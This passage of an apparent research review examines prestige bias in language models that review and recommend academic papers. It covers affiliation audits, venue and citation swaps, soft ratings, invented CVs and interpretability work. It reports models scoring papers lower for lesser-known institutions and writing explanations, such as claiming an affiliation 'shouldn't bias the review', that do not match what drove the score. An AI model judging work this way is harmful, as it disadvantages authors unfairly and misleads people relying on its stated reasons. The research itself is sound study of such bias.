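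By the same reasoning, Alharbi's gaps look less trivial. When the models received only text, the average scores of the best and worst groups of papers differed by no more than 0.2 points, so a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 between affiliations is at least a quarter of that difference. (Qwen's scores spread out more when its input included the figures.) If a conference ranked papers by such scores, even these gaps could change which ones it accepted.

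A bias can still appear when models score papers within a narrow range. The five models that Zhao and colleagues tested also used little of the scale, and four of them favoured eminent authors.

The null result may also be due to Alharbi's use of fictitious institutions as the obscure ones. A model can associate a real university with text about its reputation, but for an invented one it has only an unfamiliar, modest-sounding name. Alharbi acknowledges this limitation. It could explain why obscure affiliations hardly lowered the scores, but not why the prestigious ones, which were highly ranked institutions, hardly raised them. The scores averaged near 7, so they had room to rise. On these papers, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large were probably less responsive to a good affiliation than most of the models in other audits.

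### Newer models

The most convincing null result is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment of September 2026 that didn't favour eminent authors. The same author descriptions changed the other four models' ratings, so a weak cue can't explain this result. GPT-5.6 Sol could also tell papers apart, as its ratings correlated with those of human reviewers at about 0.35, similar to the other models. However, each model rated a paper only once under each description, so the experiment could have missed a small bias.

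GPT-5.5, from the same company, did favour the eminent author. The experiment cannot show what changed between the two models, and one exception among five models is not enough to conclude that newer ones are losing the bias.

In October 2026, Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three still newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which named no one, a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI model. The experiment didn't vary prestige. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

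His results show that an average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual documents. Gemini 4 Argon's average score for documents from "Chen" differed by 0.01 points from its average for documents from "Sergey" or with a neutral filename, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Chen's name lowered the score of a book extract by 0.23 points and raised the score of an exam answer by 0.17. If each document had been scored only a few times, those shifts would have looked like random noise.

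A prestige audit could also miss effects that cancel out. If a famous affiliation helped half the papers and hurt the other half equally, the mean shift would be zero. That would not be a general prestige bias, but it would be unfair to the authors whose papers were hurt by something irrelevant. Alharbi's three runs and Shen's single run per paper are too few to distinguish such shifts from chance.

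In a second study, Popov used 90 documents written by AI models. All three newer models gave higher scores to documents with a person's name in the filename than to those with an AI model's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. Even these models therefore responded to a label that gave no information about the text, but this result doesn't show whether they respond to prestige.

### Why the studies disagree

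Much of the disagreement disappears when effect sizes are compared instead of statistical significance. For example, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a significant institution effect of +0.60 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and a nonsignificant effect of +0.23 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Claude runs from −0.13 to +0.59, so its result is compatible with no bias and with a bias nearly as large as Gemini's estimate.

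Several teams gave the same papers to different models, though, and found that the amount of bias depended on the model. No simple rule explains which models are more biased. Small open models showed some of the weakest effects in the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, but Alharbi's two null results came from much larger models.

Macharla Vasu's and Pataranutaporn's teams both varied the strength of the cue on the same papers and found that most models respond more to an exceptional publication record or a famous name than to a university's name. Results across studies fit this pattern, since the three null results discussed here all came from tests of affiliation, while Wang and colleagues found much larger gaps when they stated the source's standing outright.

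The amount of each paper that the models read is a less likely explanation. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) suggests that giving models the full paper might reduce the bias it found in their recommendations, but does not test this. Zhao and colleagues tested it and found that the full text reduced the bias only slightly. Studies using abstracts and studies using full papers have both produced null results, and Sajeva and Merialdo found signs of bias with abstracts alone. Zhao and colleagues also tried three prompts, which gave almost identical average gaps of 0.18 to 0.21 points.

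None of these studies compared invented institutions with real but obscure ones on the same papers. The closest test is the January 2025 experiment on economics papers, in which GPT-4o mini gave lesser-known economists no advantage over random names. If the same holds for universities, Alharbi's use of invented ones made little difference. But a model's training data may contain more about a minor university than about a minor economist, so the effect for universities needs to be tested directly.

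The form of the answer affects what an experiment can detect. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, affiliation changed the editor's scores but hardly affected its desk rejections, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a clearer preference in soft ratings than in hard ones. Accept-or-reject decisions and journal quartiles, which von Wedel's and Shen's teams used, are coarser, so they can easily miss a small preference. No team has tested the same papers in all of these formats.

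More runs make an estimate more precise without changing the size of the bias. Howell and colleagues ran each author profile 50 times, so they could detect a very small average effect on their ten articles. Shen's team used twenty times as many papers but ran each version only once, which made the sample broader but the comparison much noisier. Nobody has measured how an audit's conclusion changes with the number of runs, although anyone with data from a heavily repeated audit could do so by analysing a few runs at a time.

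Field is the hardest factor to assess. Howell and colleagues compared three broad areas of science, but with only three or four articles in each. The null results in medicine came from different models and tasks than the positive results in economics and computer science. To find out whether medical papers are less exposed to prestige bias, researchers would need to run one model, with one prompt and equally strong cues, on papers from medicine, economics and computer science.

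## Citation counts and publication venues as signals of quality

A paper can look prestigious even if it names no author. Its citation count reflects how much attention it has received from other researchers, and the name of a selective journal or conference shows that it passed a demanding review. Its reference list can also suggest standing, for example if it includes well-known work or many earlier papers by one group. A new submission has no publication venue and usually few citations, so venue and citation count matter most when a model searches the literature, recommends reading or assesses published work.

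Citation counts carry some information about quality. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human reviewers' scores and later citations, and of 0.24 to 0.38 for three methods of LLM review. Acceptance itself may account for part of the human correlation by bringing a paper more readers. An earlier study that the paper cites found correlations of only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) adds that an author's popularity also affects citations, so a citation count can reflect an author's prestige even when the name is not shown.

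### An audit of paper recommendations

The most detailed experiment on these signals is *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, from September 2026. Its models recommended papers instead of reviewing them. The team collected 1,250 computer-science papers on 25 topics and wrote 250 research questions. For each question, a model saw ten candidate papers and chose the one that best answered it. Each candidate came with its title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, and with its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

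The team tested five small open models as well as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered every question with the real metadata and with two altered versions. In the first, high- and low-standing papers swapped metadata. In one question on sentiment analysis, a paper from NAACL, a leading computational-linguistics conference, had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. It swapped metadata with a paper that had 60 citations, a top author h-index of 7 and a much less prestigious venue. In the second version, middling papers received elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations. Titles, abstracts and the order of the candidates stayed the same.

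A recommendation counted as changed if the model chose a different paper than it had with the real metadata. The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations and the boost changed 21.7%. Both figures are averages over three prompts, two of which told the models to ignore authority. With the third, neutral prompt, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations.

### What chance would produce

The team tested the 39.2% against zero, which is too low a baseline. The models ran on their default settings, which normally include some randomness, and the team did not repeat the original prompts to measure how often the choice changed anyway. A model picking at random from ten papers would change its choice 90% of the time. The models were far from random, since any two chose the same paper in 43.9% of cases, against 10% for random picks, but they may not have been fully consistent.

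Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this kind of inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared the same two chatbot answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. The audit compares two single runs, either of which can differ from the majority, so the equivalent rate of disagreement is between about 14% and 24%. Yagubyan used closely matched answers and varied their order, so the figure may not apply to ten papers in a fixed order, but some of the 39.2% is probably noise.

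The shares of recommendations that went to each group of papers are better evidence:

| Paper's real standing | Share of candidates | Chosen with real metadata | Chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent (2024–2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

The metadata affected the models' choices. The top papers' share fell by almost 20 points, which random variation cannot explain because it has no consistent direction.

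Low-standing papers rose by 8.4 points after receiving prestigious metadata, but middling papers, whose metadata stayed the same, rose by a surprising 8.2. Losing prestige therefore hurt the top papers more than gaining it helped the low ones. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with higher overall authority, which also suggests that the models were not just picking whichever paper now looked most prestigious.

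The boosted version gives weaker evidence. Models chose boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% for random picks. A better baseline would be how often models chose those same papers before the boost, which the team does not report. The team also writes that only one candidate was boosted, but a random rate of 25.6% implies that two or three in ten were.

### Differences between models

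| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after boost | Chose a boosted paper (random: 25.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.3% |

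The team defines a model's susceptibility as the average of its two rates of change. Susceptibility ranges from 17.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2.83-fold difference. Differences in consistency could explain some of that gap, because a model that often gives different answers to identical prompts would score as highly susceptible even if prestige had no effect on it. Qwen's preference for boosted papers is harder to explain this way, since it chose them far more often than chance would predict. The three larger commercial models chose boosted papers slightly less often than chance would predict, so the audit gives little evidence that inflated credentials made them favor a paper.

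### Separating venue, citations and affiliation

The swap changed every signal at once, so the team ran a separate pilot to estimate how much each one mattered. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral chose from ten entries with the same title and abstract but the metadata of ten different papers. Only the metadata and the order of the entries could therefore give an entry an advantage.

The team then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each signal changes the odds of a recommendation with the others held constant. The signals have different units, so the team measured each in standard deviations. The weights in the last column combine these estimates with a second measure of how much each signal helped predict the choice.

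| Signal | Odds multiplier for one standard deviation more | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Venue prestige | 1.24 | 35% |
| Median h-index of the authors | 1.18 | 29% |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 1.10 | 19% |
| Citations of the paper | 1.10 | 14% |
| Affiliation | 0.97 | 3% |

Venue mattered most and affiliation hardly at all, and the signals ranked in the same order in all three models. But these models are small, and the team did not repeat the pilot on the larger ones. The signals also appeared together in real papers, so the team had to use regression to separate their effects. All five signals together explained little of the variation in choices.

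The result is consistent with the audits in which a better affiliation raised a paper's score. In those experiments, the affiliation was often the only clue to the author's standing, but here the input also included the venue and every author's h-index, which are stronger cues.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of venue more directly in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They gave twelve models, all from 2024 and 2025, pairs of research papers with the same meaning, with the two papers in each pair labelled as coming from different journals or conferences. The preferred venue depended on the topic. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. A venue's name can therefore signal relevance as well as prestige. Swapping a paper's venue can make it look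 off-topic, which may explain some of the changes in the recommendation audit.

In another test, Khan and colleagues replaced the venue's name with its H5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles. The models consistently favoured the higher number. That preference can't be due to relevance, because the number doesn't indicate the venue's subject.

Newer models also respond to where a paper appears online. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as search agents. They first identified which websites each model tended to favour or avoid among search results that met the same requirements. They then paired results from favoured and avoided sites and swapped the displayed sites, keeping the titles and text the same. In searches for research papers, models chose the same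 text 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it appeared under a favoured site.

This design handles chance better than the recommendation audit does. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and with both assignments of the sites, so a model with no preference would average a difference of zero even if its answers were inconsistent. But the sources were websites rather than journals, and one site can host both excellent and poor papers, so the result shows a preference for certain sources, not specifically for prestigious ones.

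### Why choosing differs from scoring

A small preference for prestigious venues can change which of two similar papers a model recommends without changing their scores much. Suppose a model's underlying estimate of quality is 7.1 for one paper and 7.0 for another, and a less prestigious venue lowers the first to 6.9. The model now recommends the second paper, so the audit records a change, but both papers would still score 7 if the model gave whole numbers. If the first paper had started at 8.5, the same drop of 0.2 would not have changed the recommendation.

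This may be why the effect of the swap varied so much by topic, from 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms to 57.8% on text summarisation. Perhaps one candidate was more often the obvious answer for attention mechanisms. The team did not measure how close the choices were, so this is only a guess.

In experiments on chatbot answers, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that models favoured superficial qualities such as an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in four open models by rewriting the answer each model had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of direct choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

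Ties explain much of the gap. When Tripathi and colleagues used answers that followed the instructions equally well, models that scored each answer separately gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Models asked to choose between the answers declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were allowed to. Yagubyan similarly found that models usually picked a winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of ten.

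None of these experiments used research papers or prestige, but they suggest that the 39.2% is a poor estimate of how many review decisions would change. GPT-4o-mini, which the recommendation team tested separately, changed 37.6% of its choices after the swap. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, a weaker affiliation lowered the same model's scores by less than one point out of 100. The recommendation audit changed more signals and also used a different format, so comparing the two audits cannot show how much each difference contributed.

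### Citations attached to claims

Prestigious venues had almost no effect in AuthorityBench, a June 2026 benchmark. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gave an author, year and venue, and the invented ones named venues from four tiers, ranging from elite to obscure. Seven models responded to the claims, and another model judged whether their answers were factually wrong.

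Within each model, error rates across the four tiers differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. An invented citation to an obscure journal had about the same effect as an invented citation to *Nature*. The benchmark tests whether a model accepts a claim, not how it reviews a paper, so it can't show that venue names have no effect on reviews. The models also judged each claim alone, which is closer to scoring a paper than to choosing between papers from different venues.

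Whether a claim had a citation mattered more than where the cited work was published. Invented citations raised error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 points. Khurana and colleagues interpret this as pressure from authority, but a model that deferred to a citation should have become more willing to accept a true claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims, so general scepticism fits these models' results better than deference does.

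### Reference lists and displayed citation counts

Few studies have tested whether a submission's own references can raise its score. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, came closest by removing the whole reference section. The models then agreed better with human preferences but scored soundness and presentation less accurately. The experiment didn't compare prestigious references with obscure ones, so it shows only that models use the section in some way.

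No published experiment appears to have varied a submission's self-citations or shown a reviewing model different citation counts for the same paper. The closest experiments told the model about the author's publication record or total citations. Testing a displayed citation count would be easy because it takes one added line. References are harder to vary because they are part of the paper's content. Replacing a famous source with an obscure one may remove credit owed to earlier work, and a reviewer could fairly lower the score for that. A clean test would need pairs of references that support the same statement equally well but differ in prestige.

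If LLM reviewers reward impressive references, authors could exploit this with little effort and little risk of being caught. Language models may already be making reference lists more impressive for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared papers containing invented references with similar papers that had none, and found that even the genuine references in the first group favoured more productive and more highly cited authors. Reviewers also miss outright fabrication. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found 50 ICLR submissions with at least one invented reference that reviewers had not flagged.

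## What probabilities, comments and invented careers reveal about the cause

An audit that changes only the author line can show that prestige raises the score a model gives, but not why. The usual explanation is that models learn from their training text to associate famous institutions with good work. Some researchers add that later training has reduced similar responses to gender and race but has left the response to prestige in place, or only hidden it. Their evidence comes from the probabilities behind the scores, the comments in the reviews and the careers that a model invents for people at different universities.

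### Soft ratings

Before an LLM writes a rating, it gives every possible number a probability. The hard rating is the most probable number. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a soft rating, which multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a model reviews the same paper under two affiliations and gives these probabilities:

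| Affiliation | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 10% | 70% | 20% | 6 | 6.1 |
| Savannah State | 20% | 70% | 10% | 6 | 5.9 |

For MIT, the sum is 5 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.2 = 6.1. The model writes a 6 both times, so the hard ratings tie, but MIT's soft rating is higher.

The team calculated soft ratings for seven of its nine models. When Ministral 8B reviewed accepted papers, the stronger-ranked institution won only 4.3% of comparisons based on hard ratings. With soft ratings, it won 68.6% and the weaker-ranked institution won 26.6%, so the stronger one's net advantage grew from about 3 points to 42.

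Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to give helpful and fair answers, may hide this preference without removing it. On their reading, the written scores look neutral while the probabilities behind them remain heavily skewed.

### Why the gap does not show masking

Rounding would produce the same pattern without any masking of bias. Suppose a better affiliation raises every soft rating by 0.04 points and the model gives the nearest whole number as its hard rating. If the soft ratings are spread evenly, only about 4 papers in 100 will round to a higher number. The same small bias then gives the prestigious version a win in about 4% of hard comparisons and 100% of soft ones. A soft win rate also counts a lead of 0.01 points as a full win, so 68.6% shows that Ministral's preference was widespread but not that it was large.

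If alignment training had made the written scores more neutral than the probabilities behind them, the soft ratings should favour the stronger-ranked institutions more lopsidedly once ties are set aside. In most cases they do the opposite. This table, calculated from the published win rates, shows the share of untied comparisons that the stronger-ranked institutions won:

| Model | Accepted, hard | Accepted, soft | Rejected, hard | Rejected, soft |
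|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 74% | 72% | 76% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 72% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| QwQ 32B | 70% | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 59% | 54% | 57% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 58% | 55% | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 60% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 67% | 82% | 70% |

The share is lower for soft ratings in 12 of the 14 pairs. The two exceptions are the Llama models on accepted papers, where more than 95% of hard comparisons were ties, so the hard figures are based on few decided cases.

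The gender comparisons show that soft ratings break ties even when there is no preference. For accepted papers from the University of Gondar, Llama 3.1 70B's ties fell from 98.2% on hard ratings to 24.7% on soft ones, but men won 37.2% of the soft comparisons and women 38.1%. In the affiliation comparisons, most of the broken ties went to the higher-ranked institution. The soft ratings are therefore good evidence of a small preference that affects many papers, but they don't show that training has hidden a larger one.

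Soft ratings also don't capture an opinion that the model formed before it wrote the review, because the model writes its comments before the rating and the team kept those comments fixed when it calculated the probabilities. If the comments criticised the author's university, that criticism could influence the soft rating as well as the hard one.

### Comments that mention the affiliation

Some of the reviews openly treat affiliation as evidence. In the examples that Macharla Vasu and colleagues print, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite mentioned only lower-ranked institutions, and always as a concern. It flagged a paper's Savannah State affiliation for "potential lack of resources and expertise" and gave the paper a 6, compared with a 7 with the MIT affiliation. It listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern for similar reasons and gave that paper a 6, compared with an 8 with the Peking University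 affiliation.

QwQ commented on both strong and weak affiliations. It repeatedly called an affiliation with MIT, Carnegie Mellon or ETH Zurich a good sign, and it sometimes cited the author's MIT affiliation as a reason for its confidence in the review. It also wrote that it did not recognise Dong A University as a top institution but "that shouldn't bias the review", then scored the paper one point lower than under MIT. DeepSeek's larger model wrote that it expected solid work from TU Munich and gave the paper an 8. It gave the same paper a 7 under the Max Planck Institute, which is also in the stronger-ranked group.

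These are selected examples, and the team does not report how often such comments appeared. The paper describes Gemini's criticisms as occasional in one place and frequent in another.

In a few cases, QwQ's output mentioned the lower-ranked institution and gave its paper the higher score. One paper received an 8 under Savannah State, with a comment that it might be the authors' first submission to a top venue, and a 7 under MIT. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this overcompensation and suggest that fairness training might be responsible.

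Ordinary variation could also explain it. QwQ scored the weaker-ranked institution higher in about 10% of all comparisons, and some of those reviews would mention the affiliation anyway. For one paper on AI-generated training data, the printed examples include two Savannah State reviews with scores of 6 and 7. The model always gave its most probable answer, so the difference must have come from the author's name. To show overcompensation, the team would need to find that weaker-ranked institutions score higher when the review mentions them than when it doesn't.

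### Stated reasons and actual causes

In two reviews, QwQ wrote that Savannah State "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review". It scored one paper a point lower than it had with a Tsinghua University affiliation, and the other a point higher than it had with an ETH Zurich affiliation. The same sentence accompanied opposite results, so it cannot by itself explain either of them.

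A model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting plausible words, so the explanation may not describe the calculation that led to the score. A comment that an affiliation is "a good sign" might raise the rating that follows, or the affiliation might raise both the rating and the chance of such a comment.

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the explanations models gave before and after a changed detail reversed their decision. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and medical treatment. In 20% of the 140 reversals, a language-analysis program classified the two explanations as implying each other, although the decisions were opposite. The figure was 24% when the changed detail was a mark of authority or prestige. Basu and Chakraborty call the other reversals "reasoned",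 but a different explanation doesn't prove that the new reason caused the new decision.

A model can also respond to details it doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding details that significantly change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning, and reports finding some in hiring decisions. An MIT affiliation may therefore affect a paper's score even if the review never mentions it.

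An experimenter could test whether the comments affect the rating by deleting the sentence about the affiliation from a finished review and having the model produce the rating again. If the gap in ratings between institutions shrank, the comment was part of the cause. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not try this.

### Eight thousand invented careers

Howell and colleagues looked for the associations directly. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, invent five CVs for every combination of name, university and field in their audit, 8,000 in total. The model first supplied each person's doctorate, academic rank, tenure status and number of publications, then used those details to generate citation figures.

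| Average per CV | Harvard or Stanford | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| Citations per paper in its first year | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Impact factor of the journals (a measure of how often other papers cite them) | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The regressions also imply that academics at Harvard and Stanford had nearly four times as many total citations as those at the other two universities, and about 26 times the odds of having tenure. By the same estimates, roughly half of the Harvard and Stanford academics had tenure, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

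The gaps in publication output run in the same direction as real ones, since researchers at prestigious universities do publish more on average. The tenure gap runs in the opposite direction, because tenure is more common at less research-intensive American institutions, according to the national statistics that Howell and colleagues cite. GPT-4.1 nano therefore seems to have associated tenure with famous universities as another mark of success.

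The gaps in tenure and output are linked by seniority. In the published averages, all the assistant professors lack tenure and everyone else has it. The model made most people at Bridgewater State and Stanislaus junior academics, who have had less time to publish. But it still gave 7,913 of the 8,000 people a doctorate from a prestigious university.

The prompts also made the gaps more likely. They labelled each person's institution by prestige and instructed the model to use that prestige when choosing a doctoral university and setting the citation figures. The CVs therefore show what the model produces when told to use prestige, not what it infers from an author line without that instruction.

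### From invented careers to review scores

GPT-4o-mini reviewed the papers in the audit, but a different model wrote the CVs. The two models come from the same company and may share many associations, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o-mini would invent the same careers. Even if it would, those associations might not affect its reviews.

Gender and race allow a rough check. If assumptions about careers drove the scores, groups with weaker CVs should have received lower scores for their papers:

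| Comparison | Publications in the CVs | Editor's score for the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious and less prestigious university | 39.3 and 14.8 | 82.5 and 81.7 |
| Men and women | 29.6 and 24.5 | 82.2 and 82.0 |
| White and Asian names | 34.1 and 23.7 | 82.1 and 82.1 |

The first two comparisons fit the idea quite well, because the smaller gap in publications goes with a smaller gap in scores. The third doesn't fit, because the model gave people with Asian names the fewest publications of any ethnic group, but GPT-4o-mini scored their papers slightly higher than those of white authors. It also scored women's papers slightly higher than men's. Either the two models have different associations, or an association with a weaker career isn't enough to lower a score.

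Howell and colleagues write that 31.1% of the invented women and 54.6% of the invented men had tenure, which would average about 43%. Their tables imply that only about 26% of all the profiles did, so this gender comparison should be treated with caution.

Models may rely on such associations most when they lack better information. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found an average bias of 0.19 when models read vague descriptions of students and 0.07 when they read concrete measurements. But a lack of information can't fully explain prestige bias in reviews, because giving models the full text of each paper reduced the bias only slightly in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

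### Whether training has corrected for gender and race but not status

Howell and colleagues argue that alignment training has reduced models' responses to gender and race but has not targeted institutional status. Many audits do find larger effects for institutions than for names. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* reports that four small models rated job, loan and grant candidates 0.30 points higher out of ten when they came from MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Switching among English, Latino and Arabic names made no significant difference.

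The paper concludes that alignment training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name, but it did not test any model before that training. A small effect after training might mean that training removed a larger one, or that the effect was always small. The paper also used only one name for each group.

Basu and Chakraborty draw a similar conclusion from newer models. Changing marks of authority, such as replacing Harvard with a community college, reversed 5.8% of decisions, while changing names and other demographic details reversed 2.2%. But trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or substituting a synonym, reversed about 5%, so the effect of authority was barely above the noise. Much of that effect also came from investment decisions, where the rate was 22.6%, compared with an average of about 3.9% in the other nine subjects. One investment example replaced a leading bank's top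 analyst with an amateur investor's blog, which changed the source's expertise as well as its prestige.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from hiring. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed the names and colleges on CVs and had 12 models from four families score how well the CVs matched job descriptions. The first Llama model showed gender bias in about 60% of 40 occupations and racial bias in about 80%. Later Llama models showed almost none. Bias linked to college was more persistent, rising from 20% of occupations to 40% with Llama 3.1.

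The percentages count occupations with any detectable effect, whatever its size or direction, so they support the proposal less than they seem to. In Llama 3.1, attending a women's college or a historically Black college instead of an Ivy League university changed the average score by no more than about 0.03 points out of ten. For historically Black colleges, the change was zero or slightly positive, which does not fit a general preference for elite universities. In GPT-4o, the college effects had also almost disappeared, even though developers supposedly do not train against them.

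Successive Llama models differ in size, training text and general ability, as well as in alignment. The first two models could barely distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Any of these differences might explain the drop in gender and racial bias.

The claim that training has corrected for race may depend on using names to signal it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found little average difference between Black and white users when names signalled race, but often found one when dialect or an explicit statement did. In 32.4% of cases, the result from a single type of cue differed from the majority of cues on the direction of racial bias. The review audits used names to signal race and gender, so they may have missed biases that other cues would trigger. The audits also named institutions, but a university's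 name states the affiliation directly, while a person's name only hints at race.

### Evidence from training and from inside the models

A direct test would change the training and measure the bias again. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. One example is the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Pretraining teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of instructions and answers. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both its own instruction data and the other's.

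The resulting models had more similar patterns of bias when they shared pretraining than when they shared fine-tuning data. This fits the idea that prestige bias comes from the enormous amount of text that links famous universities with success. But institutional prestige was not among the biases tested, and fine-tuning strongly affected some of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, one bias in OLMo rose from 0.00 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after it.

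Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, could show how an affiliation affects the score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of models as they scored answers with and without an irrelevant cue. Each kind of cue shifted this activity in a characteristic direction. For three of the cues, the researchers added the shift to a model's activity, which biased the scores of answers that contained no cue. Subtracting the shift when an answer did contain the cue brought the scores back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

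One of the seven cues, called prestige, was a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 or to the much weaker GPT-2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the GPT-2 label lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points out of ten, while the GPT-4 label had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues did not test universities, so it is unclear whether a university's name would work through the same internal direction.

Researchers could use the same method to study affiliations. They could measure how the model's internal activity shifts when the same papers are attributed to MIT rather than Savannah State, subtract that shift and check whether the gap in scores closes. They could then look for the shift in the same model before and after alignment training. If training masks a preference, the shift should remain about as strong while its effect on the rating shrinks.

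A simpler experiment would give the ICLR papers to an open model before and after alignment training and compare the gaps in soft ratings by institution, gender and race. A model with only pretraining may not write a proper review, but researchers can still supply a fixed review and read the probabilities of the possible scores. If alignment training corrected for gender and race but not for status, the gender and race gaps should shrink and the gap between institutions should stay about the same.

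## Whether affiliation is fair evidence, and what its use does to outsiders

Language models learn in training to associate famous universities with good work. The association is partly accurate, because many researchers at leading universities have better equipment and more experienced colleagues. A reviewer can't check everything in a paper, so it may seem reasonable to count affiliation as evidence. Whether it is depends on how much a reviewer can learn from affiliation beyond a careful reading of the paper, and on whether reviewers owe authors a judgement of the paper alone. Unconventional papers are harder to judge from the text, so their authors may have the most at stake.

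### Weighing a paper against its institution's record

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a group's average to judge one of its members. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, credits the idea to economists writing in the 1970s. In the standard model, a reviewer combines the paper with the record of the place it came from:

estimated quality = w × (what the reading suggests) + (1 − w) × (the average for that institution)

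The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the reading becomes less reliable. If quality and reading errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate weight is

w = variance of quality within the institution ÷ (that variance + variance of the reading errors)

Suppose the quality of an institution's papers has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If theirs is also 1 point, w is 0.5.

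Now take two institutions whose averages are one point apart, at 6 and 5, and a reading that suggests a quality of 8:

| Paper | w | Estimate, institution averaging 6 | Estimate, institution averaging 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, easier to judge | 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Unconventional, harder to judge | 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The model therefore predicts a larger prestige effect for unconventional work, if such work is in fact harder to assess. A journal with a cut-off of 6.8 would reject only the unconventional paper from the lower-average institution, even though every paper seemed to be an 8 when read. The estimates are right on average across an institution's papers, but too low for its best and too high for its worst.

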